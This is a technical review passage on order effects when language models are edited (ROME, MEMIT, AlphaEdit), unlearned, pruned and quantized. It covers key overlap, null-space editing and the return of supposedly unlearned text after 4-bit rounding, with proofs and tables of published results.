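The same reasoning extends to interventions on different matrices. Suppose that a later matrix D turns an edited value v into an answer, and leave out everything between them. The edit chooses v so that Dv = y, where y is the new answer. If unlearning then changes D to D + stᵀ, the output becomes

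(D + stᵀ)v = y + s(tᵀv)

The edit stays intact only if v is orthogonal to t, the direction along which unlearning changed D's response. If the edit comes after unlearning, it can use a new v that gives y with the changed D, so it succeeds.

MEMIT edits fit this pattern, since they succeed much more often when applied after gradient difference than before it. But this is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any method that adapts to its starting weights will tend to do better when it comes last. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also didn't measure how much the edited values overlapped with the directions that gradient difference changed.

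### Where MEMIT goes beyond the linear model

MEMIT solves for a batch of facts together, much as in the last row of the table, so the facts within a batch of 50 have no order. Order can matter only between batches, or between a batch and another intervention.

MEMIT also calculates its keys and target values from the current model, across several layers, so an earlier intervention can change k and v as well as r. These dependencies could make the order of edits matter for facts whose original keys were orthogonal, or cancel an order effect that the linear formula predicts.

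### How much the keys of real facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap uᵢᵀkⱼ, the coefficient in the formula above, in each layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They chose 128 facts that all the models could complete, recorded the MLP key at the last token of each subject, and compared every pair.

Every layer of every model had some overlap between facts. The distribution of overlaps had a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlapped but a few overlapped strongly. Overlap tended to be lower in larger models of the same family, and it was higher in later layers than in early ones.

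In the last layer of Llama-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while those between raw keys did not. If this is also true in other layers, gradient-based methods may have more trouble keeping facts separate than ROME and MEMIT do.

The published examples of strong overlap come from the first layer. In GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven included Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and Mac OS X 10.1 with Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge, and say that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would also make the model give French as Bukovsky's.

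Spelling may explain these pairs better than meaning. The names in each pair have similar or identical endings, and the measurement uses the last token of the name. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the input to its first MLP depends only on the current token, and two names with the same last token must have identical keys there. Weaker overlaps in the first layer, such as those between Honda S2000 and Windows 2000 (0.41 in GPT-2 Large) and between Honda CBX and Final Fantasy X (0.37), also seem to follow spelling. Editors usually change later layers, where the key can also depend on the rest of the name.

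One of the seven pairs shows a problem that would persist in later layers. Its two facts say that the University of Washington is "based in" Seattle and that it is "located in" Seattle. Both prompts begin with the university's name, and the model processes the name without access to the words after it, so both facts have the same key in every layer. Two quite different facts about one subject would also have the same key. In the linear model, identical keys have an overlap of 1, and the later edit completely replaces the earlier value.

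The overlaps between unrelated subjects may each be too small to matter much. In the numerical example, reducing the overlap from 0.6 to 0.13 would leave the earlier edit at 1.11 instead of 1.24. But many small overlaps could add up over a long series of edits. Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts kept falling until it forgot them.

They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Their experiment shows that keys overlap and that repeated editing does damage, but not that the facts with the most overlap suffer the most damage. They also argue that interference accumulates linearly, yet the overlaps they measured average about zero. If the overlaps were independent, many would cancel, and the total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits. They didn't test any edits in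 a different order.

If pruning a model is like making it smaller, facts should overlap more afterwards, as they do in smaller models, and edits made after pruning should work less well. MEMIT's lower success on heavily pruned models fits this explanation, as does RMU's weaker unlearning after pruning with Wanda. Fine-tuning doesn't fit, because its edits still worked well on the same models. Hu and colleagues didn't test pruned models, so the idea that pruning increases overlap is a guess.

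### Null-space editing as a test

If edits damage old facts through shared key directions, keeping edits out of those directions should prevent the damage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, built an editor that does this. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and found its approximate null space. A projection matrix P then removes everything else from the edit Δ, so that

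(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The edited matrix therefore returns nearly the same values as before for all the sampled keys. The values would be identical if the keys had no component in the remaining directions, but Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01.

AlphaEdit treats facts from earlier edits differently. It penalizes changes to their outputs but doesn't remove their directions, which gives the update

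ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R their errors, and Kₚ the keys of all earlier edits. With fixed keys and targets, this is recursive least squares within the allowed directions. The linear model thus predicts that AlphaEdit's batches should commute with one another, even when their keys overlap. The tests below add edits in a single sequence, so they measure interference and can't confirm this.

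Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. They used zsRE and a second set of questions, CounterFact, which replaces true answers with false ones. CounterFact also tests the same kind of fact about closely related subjects, to see whether an edit has leaked. In zsRE, the equivalent test uses questions that have nothing to do with the edit. Each cell gives the score in percent before editing, after MEMIT and after AlphaEdit:

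| Model | Edited facts (CounterFact) | Related facts (CounterFact) | Unrelated facts (zsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.9 / 65.7 / 98.9 | 89.5 / 51.6 / 67.9 | 31.9 / 18.5 / 32.6 |
| GPT-J | 16.2 / 98.6 / 99.8 | 83.1 / 63.6 / 75.5 | 27.4 / 30.4 / 28.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.2 / 94.7 / 99.5 | 78.5 / 60.5 / 66.4 | 24.2 / 26.4 / 25.9 |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on edited and related facts in every model, especially Llama-3 8B, which MEMIT had badly damaged. Fang and colleagues also added only the projection step to MEMIT and two other editors. This raised their editing scores by 28% on average and general ability by 43%. This is the best evidence that edits do damage through the directions that existing facts use, because the editor stays the same and only the permitted directions change. A projection onto random directions would be a useful control, since any projection restricts how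 much an edit can change.

Even with this protection, the score for related facts on Llama-3 8B fell by almost 22 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a related subject's key may resemble the edited one more than anything in the sample.

Fang and colleagues also compared hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after the edits. They plotted the states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. MEMIT and other editors visibly shifted the whole cloud of points, while AlphaEdit barely moved it. This suggests that the effects of ordinary edits spread well beyond the edited facts. However, t-SNE can distort distances, so the plot doesn't reliably show the size of the shift.

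### Limits of null-space protection

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main editing scores on all three models, then continued to 10,000 edits and added a smaller Llama. The table shows success on edited CounterFact facts, in percent:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
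| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, so random choices would score 50%. Scores on rephrased questions and related facts were also near 50% after 5,000 edits, so by this measure the models no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up. This is plausible in principle, because each new fact adds a key whose output later edits must protect, and a matrix has a limited number of input directions. But GPT-J's recovery doesn't fit this explanation, since 5,000 further edits shouldn't free any space. The matrices also range from 6,400 input directions in GPT2-XL to 16,384 in GPT-J, so they should fill up at different points. And GPT-J and GPT2-XL showed no sudden collapse on six general language tasks. Something other than a full null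 space may have affected the scores at 5,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. On Gemma 2 2B, it reached only 45% success on CounterFact. This model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that a weight change adds directly to the hidden state. AlphaEdit had no success on Phi-3 either, but that model scored only 2% on the zsRE questions before any edit, so the failure is little evidence about null spaces. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, with 99.8% success on CounterFact.

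Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their editing scores matched those in the original paper. Part of the cause was a fault in the shared code that also affected unedited models. When they replaced the faulty function, the unedited models improved but the edited ones still wrote poor text. The null-space constraint may therefore allow damage that doesn't show up in a comparison of two answers' probabilities.

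In the linear model, the constraint limits how a new edit affects old keys, but not how later training affects the new keys. This is consistent with the heavy loss of AlphaEdit's edits under LoRA fine-tuning.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

If edits interfere mainly with related facts, factual knowledge should degrade before arithmetic and reading comprehension do. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage from applying edits one after another to several models. Most editing methods preserved the general abilities of Llama 2 7B for fewer than 20 edits. After that, some methods caused rapid losses, while others lasted for hundreds of edits. The damage was roughly equal across world knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading comprehension. After 10,000 edits, the models gave only empty or random output.

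Equal losses across abilities would be expected if small overlaps connect nearly everything in the model. But they would also occur if repeated editing made the weight changes too large for the model to work, so equal losses aren't enough to determine the mechanism.

Model size gives a slightly better test of the overlap explanation, because Hu and colleagues found less overlap in larger models. Li and colleagues edited Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Larger models lost their general abilities more slowly with ROME, as the explanation predicts, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, which might hide the effect, but the evidence is still mixed at best.

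### Whether related knowledge collides more

Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that RMU and MEMIT combine well partly because the edited facts are unrelated to the unlearned knowledge. But their experiments can't test this, because none of them edited facts related to that knowledge.

Relatedness also can't explain the differences between methods. The edited facts were equally unrelated to the unlearning targets with RMU and gradient difference, yet order affected edit success far less with RMU. Interventions can therefore fail to commute even when they target unrelated knowledge.

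The way each method protects other knowledge may matter more. Both RMU and gradient difference used Wikipedia text as their retain set, so the choice of text doesn't explain the contrast. RMU's retain term, to which Kolbeinsson and colleagues gave a weight of 1,000, keeps the hidden states for this text near their original values. Gradient difference only trains the model to keep predicting the text well, so the hidden states can change if later layers compensate. An earlier edit depends on those later layers processing its value as they did originally. This explanation fits the hypothesis, but no measurement of hidden states in these experiments supports it yet.

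There is some evidence that relatedness increases interference. In Fang and colleagues' results for GPT-J and GPT2-XL, MEMIT lowered the scores for related facts by 18 to 20 percentage points but didn't lower those for unrelated facts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two scores come from different datasets, and the unrelated questions started so low that they had less room to fall. Guo and colleagues also found that retraining a model on the true sports of half the athletes could restore the answers for the other half, which shows that a change to some facts can spread to others of the same kind.

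Neither result shows that relatedness increases order sensitivity. Yu and colleagues' experiment on unsafe answers comes closer, because the two wordings answered the same prompts, and whether unlearning one also suppressed the other depended on the order in which the model had learned them. But all the wordings were closely related, so there was no unrelated pair for comparison.

A direct test would keep the methods fixed and vary the facts being edited. For instance, one could edit facts about viruses, and separately facts about sport, before and after unlearning hazardous biology. The virus facts would have to be harmless ones that unlearning is meant to preserve, because a failed edit to a fact in the forget set could mean that the unlearning had worked.

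## Compression choices recomputed from altered weights

Compression methods use a model's current weights and activations to choose which weights to keep or how to round them. An earlier edit or unlearning step can therefore change those choices, even for weights it did not modify. The recomputed-choices hypothesis holds that order matters for this reason. It predicts larger order effects where more choices change. It is also consistent with two compression methods working better in opposite orders at the same bit width, as GPTQ and AWQ do.

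### What each method recalculates

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its input, then prunes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Editing a matrix changes its weights, which can change which ones are pruned. Suppose Wanda has to prune one of two weights in a row. The first is 0.50 and its input has norm 10, so it scores 5.0 and is pruned because the second scores 5.2. If an edit raises the first weight to 0.53, its score rises to 5.3 and the second weight is pruned instead. An edit to an earlier layer changes the input norms in later layers, so the pruning mask can also change in layers that weren't edited.

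SparseGPT also considers how well other weights could make up for a loss. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, write its score for the weight in row i and column j as

S_ij = W_ij² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj

where X holds the calibration inputs and λ is a small constant. The score is low if the other inputs largely predict input j. After removing a weight, SparseGPT adjusts the weights in later columns of the row to keep the layer's output close to the original. For example, take two inputs that each have a mean square of 1 and whose product averages 0.5. If SparseGPT removes a weight of 1 on the first input, the best correction adds 0.5 to the weight on the second.

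GPTQ makes the same kind of correction for rounding errors. With these two inputs and a quantization step of 1, suppose both weights are 0.4. The first rounds to 0, which leaves an error of 0.4, so GPTQ adds 0.2 to the second weight, making it 0.6, which rounds to 1. If an edit raises the first weight to 0.6 before quantization, that weight rounds to 1, so GPTQ subtracts 0.2 from the second weight, making it 0.2, which rounds to 0. The edit changed only the first weight, but both rounded weights change, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

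AWQ scales weights before rounding them instead of making such corrections. It multiplies the weights on each input by a scale and divides that input by the same scale, so the two operations cancel except for their effect on rounding. With a rounding step of 1, a weight of 0.4 would round to 0. With a scale of 2, it becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. That is equivalent to an unscaled weight of 0.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. AWQ gives larger scales to inputs that are larger on the calibration data, and searches for the setting that changes the layer's output least. An edit can change both the size of the inputs and the result of the search.

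Changing one weight can also change how others are rounded. In the integer formats that Harma and colleagues describe, the largest weight in a block sets the quantization step for the whole block. At 4 bits, the step is one seventh of that weight. If the largest weight is 7, the step is 1 and a weight of 0.55 rounds to 1. If an edit raises the largest weight to 8.4, the step grows to 1.2 and the weight of 0.55 rounds to 0.

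Small edits probably change few of these decisions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. An Adam-type optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so it would have moved no weight by much more than 0.00025. Typical weights in a model of this size are around 0.01, so pruning should choose nearly the same mask with or without the edit. LoRA, with its much higher learning rate, could change many more decisions.

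### Proofs for pruning and quantization

Proofs about recomputed choices exist for pruning combined with quantization. Harma and colleagues studied magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, together with rounding in blocks where the largest weight sets the step. They measured error as the distance between the original weights and the compressed ones. Writing P for pruning and Q for quantization, their first theorem is

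‖θ − Q(P(θ))‖ ≤ ‖θ − Q(θ)‖ + ‖θ − P(θ)‖

so pruning first never gives more error than the two methods' separate errors added together. The proof rests on one observation. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weight in a block (unless it removes the whole block), so the quantization step doesn't change, and each surviving weight rounds exactly as it would have done without pruning.

Their second theorem is that quantizing first can exceed this sum. Take weights of 1.4 and 0.6 and a step of 1, and keep one of the two. (A larger weight elsewhere in the block sets the step.)

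| Procedure | Result | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize only | (1, 1) | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Prune only | (1.4, 0) | 0.6 |
| Prune, then quantize | (1, 0) | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Quantize, then prune, if the tie removes the 1.4 | (0, 1) | 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 |

The errors from pruning alone and quantizing alone add up to 1.4. Pruning first gives a combined error of 1.0. Quantizing first can give 1.8, because rounding makes the two weights equal and pruning may then remove the one that was originally larger. If pruning removes the other weight, quantizing first also gives 1.0.

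A third theorem shows that quantizing first adds an error of at most 2h for each pruned weight, where h is the largest rounding error on one weight (half a quantization step for integer formats). In the example the limit is 1, so the total can't exceed 2.4. Harma and colleagues define h as a maximum over all possible blocks and say that the limit doesn't depend on the weights. Taken literally, that maximum is infinite, because the step grows with the largest weight. The proof still works if h is the largest error for the block in question.

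These theorems compare each order's error with the sum of the separate errors, but comparing the two orders directly also favors pruning first. Rounding with a fixed step can't reverse the ranking of two positive weights, so it can change which one is pruned only if both round to the same value. Suppose a > b and both round to v. Pruning first removes b, for a total error of b + |a − v|. Rounding first may remove a instead, for a total error of a + |b − v|. By the triangle inequality, the first error is never larger.

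The guarantee for pruning before rounding no longer holds when error is measured in a layer's output instead of its weights. In an example from Harma and colleagues, two weights of 0.6 and 1.3 each have an input of 1, so the output should be 1.9. A 4-bit format rounds the weights to 0.625 and 1.25. The two rounding errors partly cancel, so the output is off by only 0.025. Pruning alone removes the 0.6, and the output is off by 0.6. Doing both leaves 1.25, which is off by 0.65, slightly more than the separate errors combined. Both orders give this result, so the two steps interfere here even though their order doesn't matter.

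The proof for pruning first also doesn't extend to Wanda, which may remove the largest weight in a block if that weight has a very weak input. For example, in a 4-bit block of 7, 3 and 1, the step is 1 and rounding changes nothing, so if Wanda removes the 7 after quantization, the 3 and the 1 are still exact. If Wanda removes the 7 before quantization, 3 becomes the largest weight, the step shrinks to 3/7, and the 1 rounds to about 0.86, so quantizing first is slightly better in this case.

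### How much the changed choices cost

Harma and colleagues tested pruning and quantization in both orders on several models. The table gives perplexity for Llama 2 7B, which scores 5.12 uncompressed. Each cell lists the prune-first score, then the quantize-first score. In the last column, pruning keeps at most two of every four consecutive weights.

| Pruning method | 50% removed, 8 bits | 50% removed, 6 bits | Two of four kept, 6 bits |
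|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.94 / 8.13 | 6.51 / 10.20 | 10.68 / 18.64 |
| Wanda | 6.47 / 6.46 | 6.73 / 6.79 | 12.74 / 13.61 |
| SparseGPT | 6.51 / 6.53 | 6.77 / 6.93 | 10.86 / 11.16 |

With magnitude pruning, the order clearly matters. However, Harma and colleagues fine-tuned the magnitude-pruned models differently for each order. They trained the prune-first models at full precision and rounded once at the end, but trained the quantize-first models with rounding at every step. Training with rounding at every step was unstable, so they limited its length and learning rate.

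A test on a much smaller model, OPT-125M, varied the order and the training method separately. With rounding to 8 bits only after training, perplexity was 30.46 for pruning first and 39.04 for quantizing first. With rounding during training, it was 33.51 and 37.48. Pruning first gave lower perplexity both times, but rounding during training reduced the gap from 8.6 points to 4.0, so the training method strongly affects the gap's size. Results from three random seeds differed by only a few tenths, so random variation doesn't explain either gap.

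With Wanda and SparseGPT, used without fine-tuning, the order of pruning and rounding made little difference except in some of the harshest settings. Harma and colleagues suggest that input sizes usually preserve the ranking of weights even when rounding changes the weights. Weighting by input size does make exact ties rare, but rounding can still reverse a ranking. For example, if weights of 1.4 and 0.6 have inputs with norms 1 and 2, Wanda scores them 1.4 and 1.2. Rounding both weights to 1 changes the scores to 1 and 2. Such reversals seem to do little damage, perhaps because they mostly affect weights near the cutoff.

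Kolbeinsson and colleagues used Wanda and SparseGPT, so these small gaps count against the idea that altered masks cause the large order effects for edits. Rounding every weight to 6 bits probably disturbs the model more than 25 small fine-tuning steps, yet it rarely changed the pruning result much. Perplexity could miss damage to a few facts, but it is hard to see why mask changes would mainly affect those facts.

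### Stronger compression later

*Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* challenges the conclusion that pruning should always come first. Its rule is to apply the stronger compression method later, where the stronger method is the one that does more damage when used alone. To compare the two methods, the paper converts the damage from pruning into an equivalent amount of quantization. For example, suppose quantizing a 16-bit model gives 70% accuracy at 8 bits (2x compression) and 60% at 4 bits (4x compression). A pruned model with 65% accuracy then counts as compressed by a factor of three.

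The paper's first theorem covers cases where only one of the two methods determines what happens to each unit of the model. This holds when pruning removes whole layers, because a removed layer has nothing left to round. Let e_Q(u) and e_P(u) be the squared output errors from quantizing and from removing unit u. The advantage of quantizing first is then

β [Σ_{u in G₂} g(u) − Σ_{u in G₁} g(u)], with g(u) = e_Q(u) − e_P(u)

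where β converts error into performance. G₁ contains the units that remain only if quantization comes first, and G₂ those that remain only if pruning comes first. Any unit with the same fate in both orders contributes equally to both totals and cancels out.

Suppose pruning must remove one of three layers. Removing layer A adds an error of 4, removing B adds 5, and removing C adds much more. Rounding any layer adds 1. Pruning first removes A, and rounding the other two layers brings the total error to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If rounding makes B look like the least important layer, pruning after quantization removes B instead, and the total is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The difference comes from A and B, because C is kept and rounded in either order.

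A second theorem fixes the amount of pruning and varies the quantization. As quantization becomes milder, the advantage of quantizing first grows or stays the same. Under the proof's assumptions, however, that advantage is never positive. Pruning the original model already removes the units whose removal does the least damage, so any change that rounding makes to that choice can only make it worse. Milder rounding makes fewer such changes, which brings the advantage up towards zero.

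The results for removing 5% of the model show how this works. The quantizer was QuaRot, which rotates the weights before rounding them. SLEB removes whole transformer blocks, while SparseGPT removes individual weights. The figures are differences in perplexity, and a negative number means pruning before quantizing was better.

| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0 |
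| 7 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.017 | −0.057 |
| 4 | −49.899 | −9.379 |

SLEB matches the theory closely. From 9 to 6 bits, quantization doesn't change which blocks SLEB removes, so the order has no effect. At 5 and 4 bits, it changes the selection, and pruning first is better. SparseGPT also shows the predicted trend, but its two positive values are too small to be good evidence for quantizing first. On Llama 3 8B, rotation without rounding raised SparseGPT's perplexity by 0.014 at the same pruning level, several times either value.

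With heavier pruning, quantizing first sometimes gave better results. The advantage was often marginal for language models but substantially larger for image classifiers. The two theorems don't explain these results. When SparseGPT removes individual weights, pruning and quantization alter the same units, which the first theorem excludes. For this case the paper argues, without proof, that pruning adds an error of its own that doesn't depend on the strength of quantization, and that this could shift the whole trend upwards and make quantizing first the better order.

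The two papers' proofs are therefore more compatible than their recommendations. Harma and colleagues assume magnitude pruning and a quantization step set by the largest weight, and show that quantizing first can add error to the weights. The newer proof assumes that pruning does little damage and that quantization errors are small and symmetric. It also assumes that performance falls in proportion to the total squared error, and that an error in one layer doesn't affect the error in another. Harma and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on the last assumption. When they quantized a single layer of OPT-2.7B, a large error in an early layer persisted at about the same level through the later ones.

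The rule can fail when compression has already ruined the model, or when full retraining afterwards outweighs the effect of the order. Raising the pruning level can also break the rule, because it may increase the number of units that are pruned in one order but kept in the other. The second theorem avoids this problem only because it keeps the pruning level fixed.

In *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, Zhou and Shen (2026) ran a small test with training at every stage. They pruned half the weights of three image classifiers, quantized the classifiers to 8 bits, and trained them to imitate the original models. ResNet-18's accuracy was 79.6% with pruning first and 76.6% with pruning last, and the other two networks showed the same pattern. But pruning alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.4% to 80.4%, while quantization alone lowered it to 77.4%. Pruning was therefore the weaker intervention, and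 it comes first under both rules.

### Why the rule doesn't settle the order for edits

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that edit success for fine-tuning and LoRA was much higher when pruning came before editing. If the rule of making the smaller change first carried over to editing, the opposite order should work best, because an edit to 50 facts is a much smaller change than removing half the weights.

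The two findings are compatible because they concern different scores. The rule is about how well the whole model predicts text or performs general tasks. Fifty facts hardly affect that score, but edit success depends only on those facts.

The sequences also differ, because recompression puts heavy pruning after the edit in both orders. The question is why an extra round of pruning before the edit helps the edit survive the next round.

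### Edits that sit in surviving weights

A likely reason, though still a hypothesis, is that an edit to a pruned model depends mostly on weights that the next round of pruning will keep. Where the first round set weights to zero, the edited model has only the small values that the edit added. These have low scores, so the next round tends to remove them and keep the same weights as the first.

For example, suppose a row has weights 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, each with an input of 1, so the output is 3.5. An edit should raise the output to 4.5, and pruning removes two weights.

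| Stage | Edit first | Prune first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first pruning | – | (2, 1, 0, 0), output 3.0 |
| After the edit | (2.25, 1.25, 0.55, 0.45), output 4.5 | (2.375, 1.375, 0.375, 0.375), output 4.5 |
| After the final pruning | (2.25, 1.25, 0, 0), output 3.5 | (2.375, 1.375, 0, 0), output 3.75 |

Pruning first leaves the output closer to the target, even though the edit changes all four positions equally and the final pruning removes half of its effect. The edit-first model loses half the edit and the 0.5 that the two small weights originally contributed. When pruning comes first, the edit partly makes up for that 0.5.

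The same calculation works for any linear layer if the mask stays the same. Let R be the output that pruning removes from the original model, e the change that the edit should make, and f the fraction of the edit's effect that falls on pruned positions. The final output misses its target by

R + fe if the edit comes first, and f(R + e) if pruning comes first.

Assuming R and e are positive, pruning first therefore reduces the error by R(1 − f). If the edit changes only weights that pruning keeps, f = 0 and the whole edit survives. If it changes only weights that pruning removes, f = 1 and the order makes no difference.

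Edits made by fine-tuning change the weights so little that the pruning mask is probably almost identical in both orders. Under this explanation, the order would matter because the editor makes a different change when it starts from a pruned model, not because pruning makes different choices on an edited model, as originally hypothesized.

The editing methods also differ in which weights they change. Fine-tuning's changes included the output head, which pruning methods usually leave unpruned, as Harma and colleagues do. If Kolbeinsson and colleagues did the same, part of every fine-tuning edit was in weights that pruning could not remove. This would make f small for fine-tuning and help to explain why its edits survived so well in already pruned models.

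MEMIT may have the opposite problem. Its C₀ term limits changes on inputs that are strongly active on ordinary text, while Wanda tends to remove weights on inputs that are weakly active. Suppose two unrelated inputs have mean squares of 9 and 1, both weights are 1, and the new fact's key is (1, 1). The ROME formula puts 10% of the edit's effect on the first input and 90% on the second, whereas a gradient step would divide it evenly. Wanda scores the first weight three times as high as the second, so it removes the second weight and 90% of the edit's effect. Pruning first then recovers only a tenth of R.

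This would fit MEMIT's results at high sparsity, where edits did badly in both orders and the gap between them was small. But the calculation covers only two weights, and the real keys have thousands of correlated dimensions. Comparing MEMIT's changes with the mask would measure f directly.

Other results fit less well. SparseGPT corrects the remaining weights when it removes others, so edits to an already pruned model should survive a second round of pruning better with SparseGPT than with Wanda. At 55% sparsity, fine-tuning edits did, but LoRA edits did worse with SparseGPT. LoRA makes larger changes, so the second round may have chosen a different mask, which the linear calculation doesn't allow for.

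RMU removed less of the hazardous knowledge from models that Wanda had already pruned, which is hard to explain if changes generally survive better when made after pruning. An edit must produce a particular answer, while RMU only has to disrupt the activations. Pruning may leave that disruption intact even when RMU is applied first, so RMU would gain little from starting with a pruned model. This could explain why pruning first doesn't help RMU, but not why it makes the results worse.

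### Why GPTQ and AWQ differ

The linear calculation assumes that the second round of compression keeps the same weights as the first. If it doesn't, the edit was fitted to a model that recompression has since changed. This might explain why, at 3 bits, edits survive better if made before GPTQ but after AWQ. A second round of AWQ may largely reproduce the first, while a second round of GPTQ may not.

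AWQ rounds each scaled weight separately. If the scales and range stayed the same, a weight at an allowed value would stay there. Small changes in the scales would cause only small shifts. For instance, if a scale rises from 2 to 2.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 1.05, rounds to 1, and ends at 0.476 after division by the scale. The edit would then still apply to nearly the same model. A second quantization this close to the first could also round away a small edit, but AWQ clearly didn't do so in these tests.

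GPTQ's corrections can change the range. At 3 bits there are eight allowed values, say 0 to 7. If earlier corrections push the largest weight in a group from 7 down to 6.4 before GPTQ rounds it, that weight becomes 6. In the next round, the eight values are spread from 0 to 6, in steps of 6/7. A weight of 3 now lies halfway between two allowed values and has to move by about 0.43. Similar shifts across the group would change the model that the edit had adapted to, even if the edit was tiny.

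At 4 bits, perplexity was oddly much lower after two rounds of GPTQ than after one. This is indirect evidence that the second round changes the model a great deal, but a software fault could have produced both this difference and the order effect.

This explanation is also incomplete, because it can account for why compressing with GPTQ before the edit doesn't help, but not for why it hurts. One round of GPTQ follows the edit in either order, so editing first can give better results only if that round does more damage to an edited model that GPTQ has already rounded than to one at full precision. Nothing in the description of GPTQ requires this.

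## Small weight changes lost in rounding

Quantization could also undo an earlier intervention even if the intervention doesn't change the quantization settings. If unlearning moves most weights by much less than one quantization step, most will round to the same values as the original weights, and the compressed model may regain the knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* after finding that 4-bit models could repeat text that the same models had apparently forgotten at full precision.

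The tests always put unlearning before quantization, so they measure interference but not order sensitivity. The hypothesis still implies that order matters, because a small change affects an already rounded weight differently from an unrounded one.

### Why unlearning moves weights so little

High learning rates make unlearning more likely to damage the rest of the model, so researchers use low ones. Zhang and colleagues list peak rates of 0.00001 or less for three unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3 8B. Many methods also train on a retain set, which discourages large changes.

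They describe simple N-bit rounding by

Q(w) = s × round(w/s), with s = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where s is the quantization step and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. A weight of 0 then has to move by 12.5 before it rounds to a different value at 4 bits, but only by 0.78 at 8 bits. Unlearning should therefore survive 8-bit rounding much better than 4-bit rounding.

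A change smaller than the step can still show up in the rounded weights, although Zhang and colleagues also write that it must exceed the step. With a step of 25, a weight of 12.4 rounds to 0, but adding 0.1 makes it round to 25.

### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text. NEWS consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. In BOOKS, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is material from a fan wiki about the series. The models, Llama 2 7B for NEWS and ICLM-7B for BOOKS, were not originally trained on these texts and learned them through five epochs of fine-tuning. A second copy of each model, fine-tuned only on the retain set, shows how the model behaves if it never learned the forget set.

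Two of the six methods are gradient ascent and NPO used alone. The other four add one of two constraints to gradient ascent or NPO. The first constraint is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and adding it to gradient ascent gives gradient difference. The second uses KL divergence to penalize predictions on the retain set that differ from the original model's.

The verbatim score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text. The question score compares the model's answers about the forget set with the correct answers. Each cell gives the score at full precision, then the score after rounding the weights to the nearest 4-bit value.

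| Model | NEWS, verbatim | NEWS, questions | BOOKS, verbatim | BOOKS, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 54.4 | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 13.6 | 28.9 / 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 50.1 | 0.0 / 17.9 | 2.9 / 33.7 |
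| Gradient ascent, KL | 14.1 / 33.8 | 27.1 / 50.9 | 13.0 / 75.6 | 15.1 / 34.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 / 16.2 | 0.0 / 25.4 | 0.0 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 5.3 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.3 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 66.0 | 13.4 / 31.9 |
| NPO, KL | 16.6 / 34.1 | 36.6 / 53.7 | 12.4 / 70.9 | 13.7 / 34.2 |

Rounding to 4 bits raised both scores for all four constrained methods, often almost to the level of the quantized model without unlearning. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as the hypothesis predicts. On BOOKS, for example, the verbatim score for gradient ascent with KL was 12.4 at 8 bits.

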